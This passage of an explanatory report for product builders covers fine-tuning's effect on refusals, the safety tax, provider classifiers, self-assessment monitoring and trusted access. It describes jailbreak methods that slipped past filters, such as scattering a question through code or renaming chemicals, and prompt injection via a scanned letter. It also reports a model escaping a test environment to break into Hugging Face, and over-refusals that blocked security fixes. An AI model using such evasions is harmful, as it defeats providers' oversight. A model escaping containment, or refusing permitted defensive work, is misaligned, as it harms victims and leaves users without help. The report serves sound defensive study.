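where a larger α means a stricter fairness constraint. They then fine-tuned the last layer of each classifier with a fairness penalty of its own. They used three definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires the model to predict "water bird" equally often for both backgrounds. Equalised false positive rates require it to mistake land birds for water birds equally often, and equalised odds add the same requirement for correct predictions of water birds. By varying the definitions, α and the random seed, the researchers produced more than 10,000 models.

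As the upstream constraint became stricter, the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness for the fine-tuned models got worse. The upstream definition of fairness affected this trade-off more than the downstream definition did. Surprisingly, using the same definition at both stages did not consistently help.

These results probably overstate how tightly an upstream developer constrains a product builder who fine-tunes a language model. In both the theorem and the experiment, fine-tuning could change only the last step of the calculation, whereas LoRA and full fine-tuning also change how a model processes its input. The results are still a reason to test candidate models on all of the builder's goals together, since a model that looks good on accuracy and fairness separately may be unable to achieve both at once.

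#### Earlier work on bias

Before chat models became common, researchers asked a similar question about social bias. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) were optimistic that reducing bias in an upstream model could also reduce bias in the models that others fine-tuned from it.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found little benefit from reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to guess people's occupations from online biographies. The classifier recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography used "he" as when it used "she". Reducing the bias in RoBERTa's word representations beforehand left that ratio roughly the same, however strongly they applied the correction.

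The fine-tuning data explained much more of the difference. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the classifier's relative success with those biographies was 6.5% higher. But balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation had almost no effect. In a second task, which was to spot toxic comments, deleting every mention of groups such as gay people reduced bias only in models without pretraining. Steed and colleagues suspect that a pretrained model has already learned the associations from other text.

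Steed and colleagues mostly tested whether one property survived fine-tuning, while Hopkins and colleagues looked at what a builder had to give up to achieve two properties. An upstream correction can therefore seem to be gone when only one property is tested, yet still limit a builder's options. For refusals, the developer's timing also matters. Sam and colleagues found that the point in pretraining when safety material is introduced affects how much safety survives fine-tuning on maths.

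### Task training and safety training in sequence

If training on a task weakens refusals, a builder might add a round of safety training at the end. This can restore the refusals but make the model worse at the task.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated both effects with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They used two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, from before and after another team trained it to reason. They then trained the reasoning version on 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, or SafeChain, whose examples contain long reasoning.

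| Stage of training | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful questions that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model much safer but erased all the gains from reasoning training. SafeChain harmed reasoning less but also improved safety less. On another model, LIMO32B, it reduced the score on a graduate-level science test from 49.5% to 41.4% without reducing harmful answers.

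Huang and colleagues call the loss a safety tax, another name for the alignment tax. They tested only safety training done after reasoning training, so their results do not show that a model must always trade off safety against reasoning.

### Reducing the alignment tax

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax on reasoning as

tax = max(0, *J*_before − *J*_after),

where *J* is the average score on harmless reasoning tasks before or after safety training. If the score improves, the tax is zero. The definition depends on which tasks the tests include. A model could pay no tax on maths and still get worse at summarising consultations.

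#### Rewriting the safety examples

Safety examples often come from another model or from people, so their style differs from that of the model being trained. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that this mismatch causes much of the damage. Before training the model, they had it restate each example in its own words. They kept the original if the rewrite was too long or commented on the instructions.

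Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before safety training. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered the average to 18.5%, but training on the rewritten ones lowered it only to 48.7%. The average safety score was slightly lower with the rewritten examples, at 96.3% compared with 99.5%. Rewriting helped less with STAR-1, a set of examples with more careful reasoning, where it improved the reasoning score only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

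Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. The model could apparently already recognise harmful requests and needed only a few examples to refuse them, which fits Cao and colleagues' probe results.

#### Correcting each training step

Training changes a model in small steps, each in a direction called a gradient. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, remove the part of each safety step that would affect general ability. They use a small set of ordinary examples to find the directions that matter for abilities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. If *g* is the safety gradient and the columns of *U* are those directions, the corrected gradient is

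*g*′ = *g* − *U*(*U*ᵀ*g*).

For example, suppose a model had only two weights, and ability depended on the first. A safety gradient of (3, 4) would become (0, 4), so the step would change only the second weight.

The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning on safety examples.

| Method | Safety (StrongREJECT) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Recall of facts (SimpleQA) |
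|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 44.8% | 64.3% | 3.3% |
| Ordinary safety training | 90.5% | 57.3% | 0.8% |
| Averaging old and new weights | 66.7% | 61.7% | 2.2% |
| Mixing in general examples | 70.4% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Corrected gradients | 87.4% | 63.0% | 3.6% |

The correction kept most of the safety gain and nearly all of the model's ability to follow instructions. Training took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary safety training and 4 hours 5 minutes with general examples mixed in. Model merging, which averages the old and new weights, did less well here than its reputation suggests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which it was the best remedy.

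The correction protects only the abilities that the reference examples represent. The protection is also approximate, because the correction treats each training step as very small. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues used only reference examples of helpfulness, the model recovered much less of its factual recall. Someone training a medical model should therefore include medical examples among the reference examples.

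*SAVeR²* combines a similar correction with reinforcement learning on a mix of safety, reasoning and harmless examples. It changes the safety gradient only when that gradient conflicts with the reasoning gradient. In the two-weight example, if the reasoning gradient were (1, 0), a safety gradient of (3, 4) would stay the same because it also helps reasoning, while (−3, 4) would become (0, 4). Sun, Liu and colleagues tested models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters and report better safety and fewer over-refusals with no loss of general reasoning.

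Few product builders can use these gradient methods, because hosted fine-tuning services usually accept examples and a few settings but don't let customers change the training algorithm. *Alignment Pretraining* counts implementation complexity as part of the safety tax, and rewriting examples is the easiest of the three remedies for a builder to implement. The notes company could send its safety examples to the hosted model and ask it to restate them.

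### A retesting procedure for product builders

A builder can't eliminate the risk that fine-tuning will weaken a model's refusals, but it can detect the problem before release. It needs the provider's help to do this, and the table shows how the two can divide the work when the model is on a hosted service.

| Step | Product builder | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record a baseline | Tests the original model for safety and task performance | Keeps that version available; shares its safety tests and the settings it used |
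| 2. Try prompting alone | Adds instructions and sample outputs to the prompt, then repeats the tests | Gives advice on prompts for that model |
| 3. Prepare the training data | Mixes in refusals and safe answers | Supplies safety examples that suit the model; screens uploaded data |
| 4. Fine-tune | Trains several versions | Lets customers set the random seed and save intermediate versions |
| 5. Retest | Repeats every test from step 1 | Runs its own tests and probes on the new versions |
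| 6. Report | Sends the results and examples of failures | Names a contact, investigates and warns other customers |

With open weights, the builder runs the probes itself, and the developer should publish the tests, settings and safety examples along with the model.

The notes company needs three sets of tests for its baseline. The first contains harmful requests that the model should refuse. The second contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a doctor asking what dose of a drug is lethal while treating an overdose. The third contains consultation recordings with notes that doctors have checked. The company should test the whole product and, where the provider allows it, the model on its own, because a classifier can block harmful requests and hide that the model has become less likely to refuse them.

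**Prompting.** A detailed template and a few sample notes may improve the drafts enough to make fine-tuning unnecessary. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't weaken the safety training the way fine-tuning does, although an instruction to "always produce an answer" could still discourage refusals. Longer prompts cost more per request, so a company with many users still has a reason to consider fine-tuning.

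The safety examples should include harmless requests with full answers, or the model may learn to refuse anything that mentions an overdose. The studies above don't settle how many safety examples to use. Ten were enough in one experiment, but in another, mixing general examples into safety training considerably reduced the safety gain. The company can train versions with 1%, 5% and 10% safety examples and compare them. Given what Huang and colleagues found, mixing the safety examples in with the clinical notes seems safer than adding a separate round of safety training afterward.

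**Retesting.** The company should train at least three versions of each mixture with different random seeds, because results can vary a lot between seeds. It can choose a version with one set of tests and confirm the choice with a fresh set, since the best score may be partly due to luck. People should also check a sample of the automated judgements. The two language models that Cao and colleagues used as judges agreed on 98.7% of answers after LoRA training but only 93.3% after full fine-tuning.

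A useful report gives the model version, a description of the training data, the scores before and after fine-tuning, and a few failures with patient details removed. The company should send this report even if its fine-tuning stays far below the threshold at which EU law would treat the company as a model provider.

### An example of the decision

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The notes company has 1,000 tests of each type. Before training, it decides to accept a fine-tuned model only if it can be reasonably confident of three things in comparison with prompting alone:

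- The model answers at most 2 percentage points more of the harmful requests.
- It refuses at most 3 points more of the harmless requests.
- The share of notes with a serious error falls by at least 1 point.

| Version | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Notes with a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, basic prompt | 2.0% | 4.0% | 15.0% |
| Original model, detailed prompt | 2.0% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
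| Fine-tuned on notes only | 14.0% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Fine-tuned on notes and safety examples | 2.6% | 4.8% | 6.0% |

The model trained on notes alone writes the best notes, but the company rejects it because it answers harmful requests at a rate 12 percentage points higher.

The model trained with safety examples looks acceptable, but small differences could be due to chance. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* tests, an approximate 95% margin of error for the difference is

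1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*].

For harmful requests, the increase is 0.6 points with a margin of 1.3, so the true increase is unlikely to be more than 1.9 points. For harmless requests, the increase is 0.8 points with a margin of 1.8, so the upper limit is 2.6. Serious errors fall by 4 points with a margin of 2.4, so the true improvement is probably at least 1.6 points. The model meets all three conditions, so the company accepts it.

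A smaller improvement would have changed the decision. If 8.5% of the fine-tuned model's notes had contained a serious error, the improvement over prompting would have been 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. The company could not have ruled out that fine-tuning made no difference, and it should have kept the original model with the detailed prompt.

The company should also report the rejected model to the provider. Other customers may be about to fine-tune the same model on clinical notes alone, and the provider can warn them or offer them the safety examples that worked.

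## Setting the provider's filters and access levels

A builder on a hosted service sends every request through the provider's filters, even if it has fine-tuned the model. The provider chooses which subjects the filters cover, how high a score triggers them, what happens to a flagged request and which customers get looser settings. The notes company can't change most of these choices, but they affect which drafts its doctors receive.

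### How filters screen a conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic's researchers put around a Claude model. The input classifier checks the whole request. The output classifier evaluates the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the answer. Users can start reading right away because the service doesn't have to check the finished answer first.

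The researchers trained both classifiers mainly on artificial examples. They wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of what to permit and block. For chemical weapons, the permitted categories included explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden ones included purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then produced requests and answers for each category. The researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. The permitted categories matter to builders because they help keep the classifiers from blocking harmless requests.

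In an automated test, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of real Claude.ai traffic it refused by 0.38 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues had also invited 405 people to attack an earlier, stricter version, with rewards of up to $15,000. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had found a jailbreak that made the model answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The researchers traced one apparent success to a fault in the service, which had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. A provider therefore has to test the whole service as well as the classifier.

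#### Making the filters cheaper

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways round such a pair of filters. An attacker can scatter a harmful question through a long piece of computer code and ask the model to reassemble it, so the input classifier receives only fragments. An attacker can also have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which a classifier that checks only the answer can miss. The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request. It withstood attacks better but cost 50% more to run.

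To reduce compute, they added a smaller classifier that screened all traffic and sent about 10% of it to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange and the smaller one uses a third of a unit, the average is about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The smaller classifier can have many false positives because a flag only leads to a second check.

The final version used a probe as the first stage. For a typical model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combined their scores.

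| Filters | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real requests flagged for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The costs in the table are relative to the older filters, so 3.5 means 3.5% of what those filters cost, not 3.5% of the cost of running the model. If the older pair added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as in the first paper, the new system would add less than 1%. This conversion is rough because the older pair in this comparison differed from the one that Sharma and colleagues tested. The pair in this comparison refused 0.073% of real requests, so most of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% probably did not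 come from the new design.

The jailbreak rates are also uncertain, because the last row is based on one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts and the row above it on five in 569,000. It matters more to medical builders that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Even if the average rate of false flags is low, the rate at an infectious-disease clinic can therefore be much higher.

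### Choosing the threshold

Harmful sessions are rare, so even an accurate filter can flag mostly harmless ones. Take a million sessions, of which 0.1% are harmful, and a filter that catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The number of flags is

1,000 × 0.95 + 999,000 × 0.01 = 950 + 9,990 = 10,940.

About 91% of the flagged sessions are harmless. Catching every harmful session would barely change that share, but reducing the false-positive rate to 0.05% would lower it to about a third, with about 500 false positives and 950 correct flags.

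The share also depends on who uses the product. If only one in 100,000 of the notes company's sessions is harmful, the original filter would flag about 1,000 harmless sessions for each harmful one.

A provider can catch more harmful sessions by lowering the score that triggers the filter. Suppose a lower threshold catches 99% of harmful sessions but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, it catches 40 more harmful ones than the higher threshold and flags 39,960 more harmless ones, or 999 for each additional catch. The change is worthwhile only if missing a harmful session does at least 999 times as much damage as wrongly flagging a harmless one. That is plausible for instructions to make a nerve agent, but not for a spam email. A provider therefore needs different thresholds for different harms.

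Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why a provider might deliberately block requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin helps because many jailbreaks are narrow and get only slightly past the filter. If the margin is wide, such a jailbreak unlocks a task that was probably harmless, and the dangerous tasks stay blocked.

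The margin places a large burden on users. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's filters triggered in under 5% of sessions. The 0.05% in the classifier paper is not directly comparable, because it counts requests rather than sessions and covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's filters also covered cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model.

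### What to do with a flagged request

The right threshold depends on what the provider does after a flag, because a false positive does far more harm when it stops a doctor's work than when nobody notices it.

| Response | What the user receives | Effect of a false positive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No answer | Work stops | Attackers can see what triggers the filter and try again |
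| Warn or steer | A caution, or an answer written under extra instructions | Slight annoyance or a less useful answer | The model may not follow the instructions |
| Fall back | An answer from another model | Usually a weaker answer | The other model may be easier to misuse |
| Review afterwards | The normal answer | Staff may read a private conversation | The harm may already have happened |

Refusal suits requests where even a partial answer could cause serious harm. Steering, which Anthropic uses alongside blocking, adds instructions to the model's prompt when a classifier detects likely misuse. Steering better suits subjects such as self-harm, where a flat refusal could leave someone without help.

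Warnings can also apply to an account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, lets the company warn suspected violators, slow or limit their access, or suspend it. The policy covers people who use Claude through a cloud provider or inside someone else's product. The notes company should therefore be able to identify and block a misused hospital login itself, before the provider has a reason to restrict the whole product.

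A provider can set a stricter threshold if it sends flagged requests to a fallback model instead of refusing them, because most users still receive an answer. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the service tells the user. Anthropic argues that this is a far better experience than a refusal. But *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes the Fable 5.1 system card as reporting that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

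A builder also has to plan for two models. At launch, Fable's filters sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic has since narrowed them. A notes assistant built on Fable might therefore use one model for orthopaedic notes and another for some of the infectious-disease notes. The company should test both models, check that its template works with each, and record which one wrote each draft. Otherwise, if the second model caused a rise in errors at one clinic, the company might blame the doctors' recordings.

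Telling users about a fallback makes these checks possible. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* criticises a different measure, which silently reduced Fable's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. It argues that the border between that work and other AI research, including safety research, is extremely blurry. If a provider weakens answers without notice, a builder can't tell a safeguard from an ordinary mistake by the model. Hiding the safeguard makes it harder for attackers to learn where the filter is, but the provider has to weigh that benefit against the risk of confusing legitimate users.

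### Asking the model to assess its own conversations

Reviewing conversations afterwards used to require a second model to reread them, which is expensive when they are long. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a cheaper method that Anthropic has used since June 2026:

1. The model answers the user as normal.
2. The service adds a short hidden instruction that asks the model to assess the conversation's safety.
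3. The model reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should look. It also gives a one-sentence reason.

The service has stored the model's calculations for the conversation, so the model does not have to process the text again. The assessment adds less than 2% to the computing cost, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method. Users do not see the assessment, and it does not become part of the conversation.

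The researchers compared Claude Fable 5's assessments with the flags of a stronger classifier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations the classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, so a type of misuse that both overlook does not count as a miss. The share of all misuse that self-assessment catches could therefore be lower.

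Larger models did much better at this task. 凤凰网 reports that, at the same false-positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. Anthropic first trained the model to imitate assessments by a stronger one, then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate labels and priorities. When the researchers left all examples of fraud out of the training data, the model still caught more than 80% of fraud cases, so it had not simply memorised a list of forbidden subjects.

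Self-assessment was much less effective as a live filter. When the service used it to block requests immediately, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see what was blocked and reword it. Anthropic instead groups the flags by organisation each day and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety team. This method revealed that a single API customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. It also led the team to a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate romance and investment scams.

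Grouping also makes a 1% false-positive rate more manageable. A customer with 100 harmless conversations a day would receive about one false flag a day on average. If false flags were independent, the chance of five or more in a day would be about 0.4%. But an infectious-disease clinic's conversations resemble one another, so a model that wrongly flags one discussion of anthrax exposure may wrongly flag the next ten. The notes company should therefore tell the provider in advance what kinds of clinics it serves.

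Self-assessment is also less independent than a separate classifier. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a prompt that gets the model to give a harmful answer may also get it to judge that answer acceptable. A small separate classifier is worse at interpreting the conversation, but the attacker's prompt has not already compromised it. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model cannot bypass. The evidence favours this combination, since self-assessment's results on live blocking are too weak for it to replace the other filters, and Zhang and colleagues themselves describe it as an additional layer.

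### One model with two levels of safeguards

A provider can give some customers more freedom without training a second model for them. Anthropic, for example, offers one set of weights under two names. Claude Fable has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Claude Mythos has some of those filters removed, and only vetted customers can use it.

With two access levels, a provider can still remove some filters for a group of users and keep others. When Anthropic launched the first pair in June 2026, security partners received Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters. The company planned to remove the biology and chemistry filters for selected biology researchers but keep the cybersecurity ones, so that a vaccine researcher could discuss pathogens without also getting help with hacking.

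Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) keeps this design. Organisations that want to use Mythos 5.2 for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply through one of two verification programmes.

If a provider filters a subject out of the training data, trusted laboratories lose access to it along with everyone else. If the provider instead uses one set of weights with adjustable filters, it can change a filter in days and give different customers different settings. But the dangerous ability is still in the model, so protection depends on the filters and on giving each account the right permissions. This design also can't work with open weights, because users can run them without the filters.

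Permissions can fail without any attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, intended for internal use, that exempted Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from its biological and chemical weapons classifiers. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors had access to the unfiltered models. Outside vendors had vetted them, many without adequate screening. The setting also turned off the logging of flagged conversations, so finding them later required going back to the raw transcripts.

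A provider can limit such damage by using separate settings for blocking and logging. Trusted customers may need to get past a block, but the provider should still log their conversations. It should also regularly send test requests from each type of account, including its own, to check that the filters respond as intended.

### Who can get looser safeguards

Trusted access schemes replace some automatic blocking with checks on the customer. Anthropic and OpenAI both run them, but their approvals cover different subjects and come with different conditions.

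#### Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, the life-sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants and accepted only US organisations, and the cybersecurity programme did not yet include Mythos, according to paddo. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through either programme.

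According to ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an angry post by a product engineer, applicants to the cybersecurity programme have to provide an identity card or passport, wait several business days and give up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval.

The retention rule also affects customers who never apply. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It does this because some attacks are spread over many requests, and staff can detect them only by comparing those requests. Anthropic says that it will not train new models on this data, that it logs every time a person looks at it, and that it deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

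Anthropic announced that the rule would also cover future models with similar or greater capabilities. That would include Fable 5.2, but the notes company should confirm this in writing before sending patient data. If a hospital has been promised that no outside company stores its records, it could not use the model under a 30-day rule.

#### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, covers only cybersecurity and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for work such as analysing malware and checking fixes. Daybreak Red also covers advanced security testing. OpenAI reduces refusals on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only for customers with Daybreak Red. With Blue, both models keep their standard safeguards, although GPT-6 Sol and some older models refuse less.

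Individuals can apply for Blue but usually not for Red. According to OpenAI, they need a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key, and must pass an identity check. The check includes a government identity document, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains. Organisations go through a separate review of their security work and intended use. The scheme is not available in every region, and buying a large contract does not guarantee approval.

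Approval takes effect only once an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects, and Daybreak must be active for each request. Even then, the service may block, slow or reroute a request, and the model may refuse it. The specialised model GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval and accepts requests only from listed internet addresses.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What approval provides | Mythos 5.2, with some filters removed | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (Red only) |
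| Subjects | Cybersecurity or life sciences | Cybersecurity |
| Who can apply | Organisations, for Mythos 5.2 | Organisations, for Red; individuals too, for Blue |
| Identity checks | Identity card or passport for the cybersecurity programme, according to ./techtipsy | Organisational review; identity document and security key for individuals |
| Data retention | 30 days under the rule for Mythos-class models | Approval does not include zero data retention, which is a separate arrangement |
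| Waiting time | Several business days for the cybersecurity programme, according to ./techtipsy | No published time |

The most important condition for product builders is that they may use Daybreak only for internal work. OpenAI forbids customers to resell it, embed it in a product or use it to handle their own customers' requests, and refers companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme. The notes company could use Daybreak to look for weaknesses in its own software, but it would have to keep that project separate from the one that serves hospitals.

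Daybreak is for cybersecurity, so it would not help with a blocked note about an infection. Anthropic's life-sciences programme is more relevant, but it is meant for biomedical research, and writing up ordinary consultations may not qualify. The company will probably have more success sending the provider examples of wrongly flagged notes, with patient details removed.

#### Access through a cloud reseller

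Resellers apply their own filters, such as AWS's configurable Guardrails and Google's child-safety classifier, in addition to the model provider's. Loosening a reseller's filter therefore does not give a customer trusted access to the underlying model.

The newest models may also be missing from a reseller's version of a trusted-access scheme. For customers who use Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, OpenAI lists two models from the GPT-5.6 generation and none from GPT-6.2. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI limits its more permissive models on other companies' platforms because it has less direct visibility into the user, the setting and the purpose of a request. The same reasoning applies to customers whose data OpenAI does not keep.

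A builder choosing between a direct contract and a reseller should therefore ask, for the exact model it plans to use, whose filters run, which of them it can change, who stores the requests, and whether any trusted access it already has will carry over.

### Builders' complaints and the providers' reasons

The engineer behind ./techtipsy asked Claude Code to look for security problems in a product he worked on. It found one that needed only a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it from making the change. He objected to handing over a passport for permission to protect his own service, and used open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 to fix the problem instead. He argued that criminals can use such models without asking anyone.

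*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) makes a similar case for professional security teams. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, its usual cloud model refused to help. Switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Bianco points out that most organisations could not have switched so quickly, and recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and keep an alternative ready.

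Providers reply that the same request can come from a defender or an attacker, and that they often cannot tell which from the text alone. They also argue that their strongest models can do things that freely available models cannot. Anthropic therefore expects determined people to attack its filters, and says it chose broad filters so that it could release Fable's other abilities sooner.

Much of this disagreement depends on how far ahead the provider's model is. If an open model can do the same task, blocking that task inconveniences defenders and barely slows attackers. Bianco believes that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. The evidence from Fable 5 is mixed. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws that one jailbreak of Fable 5 revealed, which supports the builders' complaint about this particular block.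 But the task was inside the safety margin, and Anthropic claims that Mythos is much more capable than other models at the tasks the margin is meant to protect.

The complaint about delay is easier to address. Several business days is too long to wait while an intruder is reading patient records, so a provider could publish a decision time and offer a faster route for companies under attack. It could also check in advance that a customer owns the software it wants to test. Until providers do this, the notes company should apply for trusted access for its security staff before they need it, and keep an open-weight model that those staff have already tested.

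## Adding safeguards in the product

The notes company has little control over the provider's filters, but it decides what reaches the model and what happens to each draft. Its earliest design decisions tend to be the cheapest safeguards because they can prevent a risk from arising.

### The task and the standing instructions

If the assistant accepts only consultation recordings and returns only a note with fixed fields, users have no text box for questions about weapons, and patients have no chatbot to become dependent on. An upstream developer can't narrow its model this way because other customers need it for other work. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises builders to consider misuse "from the earliest possible stage", especially if a product supports messaging, uploads or image editing. The notes company should therefore reconsider the risks before it lets patients send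 photographs.

A narrow product is also less useful. If it can't write referral letters, a doctor has to write them by hand, or may paste the transcript into a general chatbot, where none of the company's safeguards apply. It may be safer for the product to include the extra tasks doctors do every day than to leave doctors to find their own tools.

Standing instructions, also called a system prompt, are text that the product adds to every request. The company can tell the model to record only what the transcript supports, to state who has each diagnosed illness, and to write "not discussed" in empty fields. Instructions suit rules that differ between products, such as whether to state a lethal dose, and the company can change them in minutes. They also add to the cost of each request. With 1,500 tokens of instructions, a hospital group that writes 10,000 notes a day pays to process an extra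 15 million tokens daily.

The model may also fail to follow an instruction, or follow it too broadly. Telling it to leave out anything uncertain should reduce invented details, but may also make it drop a symptom that the patient mentioned only once.

### Limits on data and tools

If a rule must always hold, the company should enforce it in ordinary software. For example, the software can give the model read-only access, and only to the record of the patient who has the appointment. The model then can't copy an allergy from another patient's record, whatever instructions it receives. The model provider could not enforce this rule because it does not know which patient has the appointment.

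The same limits reduce the damage from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document the model will read. A scanned referral letter might contain an instruction to email the patient's history to a stranger, but a model with no email tool can't follow it. The drawback is that the assistant also can't check the record of a patient's mother when a doctor mentions an inherited disease, or send a prescription to the pharmacy.

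The company can also send the provider less personal data. Privacy Filter, an open-weight model from OpenAI (2026), finds names, addresses, account numbers and five other kinds of private detail. It can run on a laptop, so the company can replace a patient's name with a placeholder before the transcript leaves its machines, then restore the name in the finished draft.

On a general benchmark, Privacy Filter found 98% of the identifying tokens, and 94% of the tokens it marked were correct. On artificial medical consultations and legal questions, those figures fell to 79.5% and 41.4%. Part of the drop comes from that dataset's labels, which count only details about the person asking the question, so masking a relative's name scores as a mistake. Fine-tuning Privacy Filter on a tenth of the training examples raised both figures to about 96%.

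The filter may miss more private details in transcripts of speech. When OpenAI tested it on text with numbers spelled out as words, it found only 67% of them. In a test with a clue before each detail, such as "my home number is", it found 95.6% in English but between 71.5% and 82.1% in eleven other languages. Masking too much is also a problem in medicine. Masking a date of birth can hide the patient's age from the model, and a filter might mistake the "Hodgkin" in Hodgkin lymphoma for a patient's surname. OpenAI advises medical users to test the filter on their own text and keep human review, and warns against treating its output as anonymous.

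### Checks on inputs and outputs

The provider's misuse filters don't catch clinical errors, but a simple program can compare every drug and dose in a draft with the transcript and the patient's record. This takes milliseconds and costs almost nothing, though it may flag a correct draft if the doctor said "half a gram" and the note has "500 mg". Deciding whether a conversation supports a diagnosis takes more judgement, so the company might pay for a second model to compare the two, which could add several seconds to each note.

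#### Safeguard models that the builder runs

Some upstream developers supply models for this kind of checking. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. A builder gives the model a written policy and a piece of text, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). For a patient chat, the notes company could write a policy that flags any message about changing a dose, then revise it the next day without retraining the model.

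OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with Safety Reasoner, a similar tool that OpenAI uses internally, and with a general-purpose model of the time.

| Model | Every policy judged correctly | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
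| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
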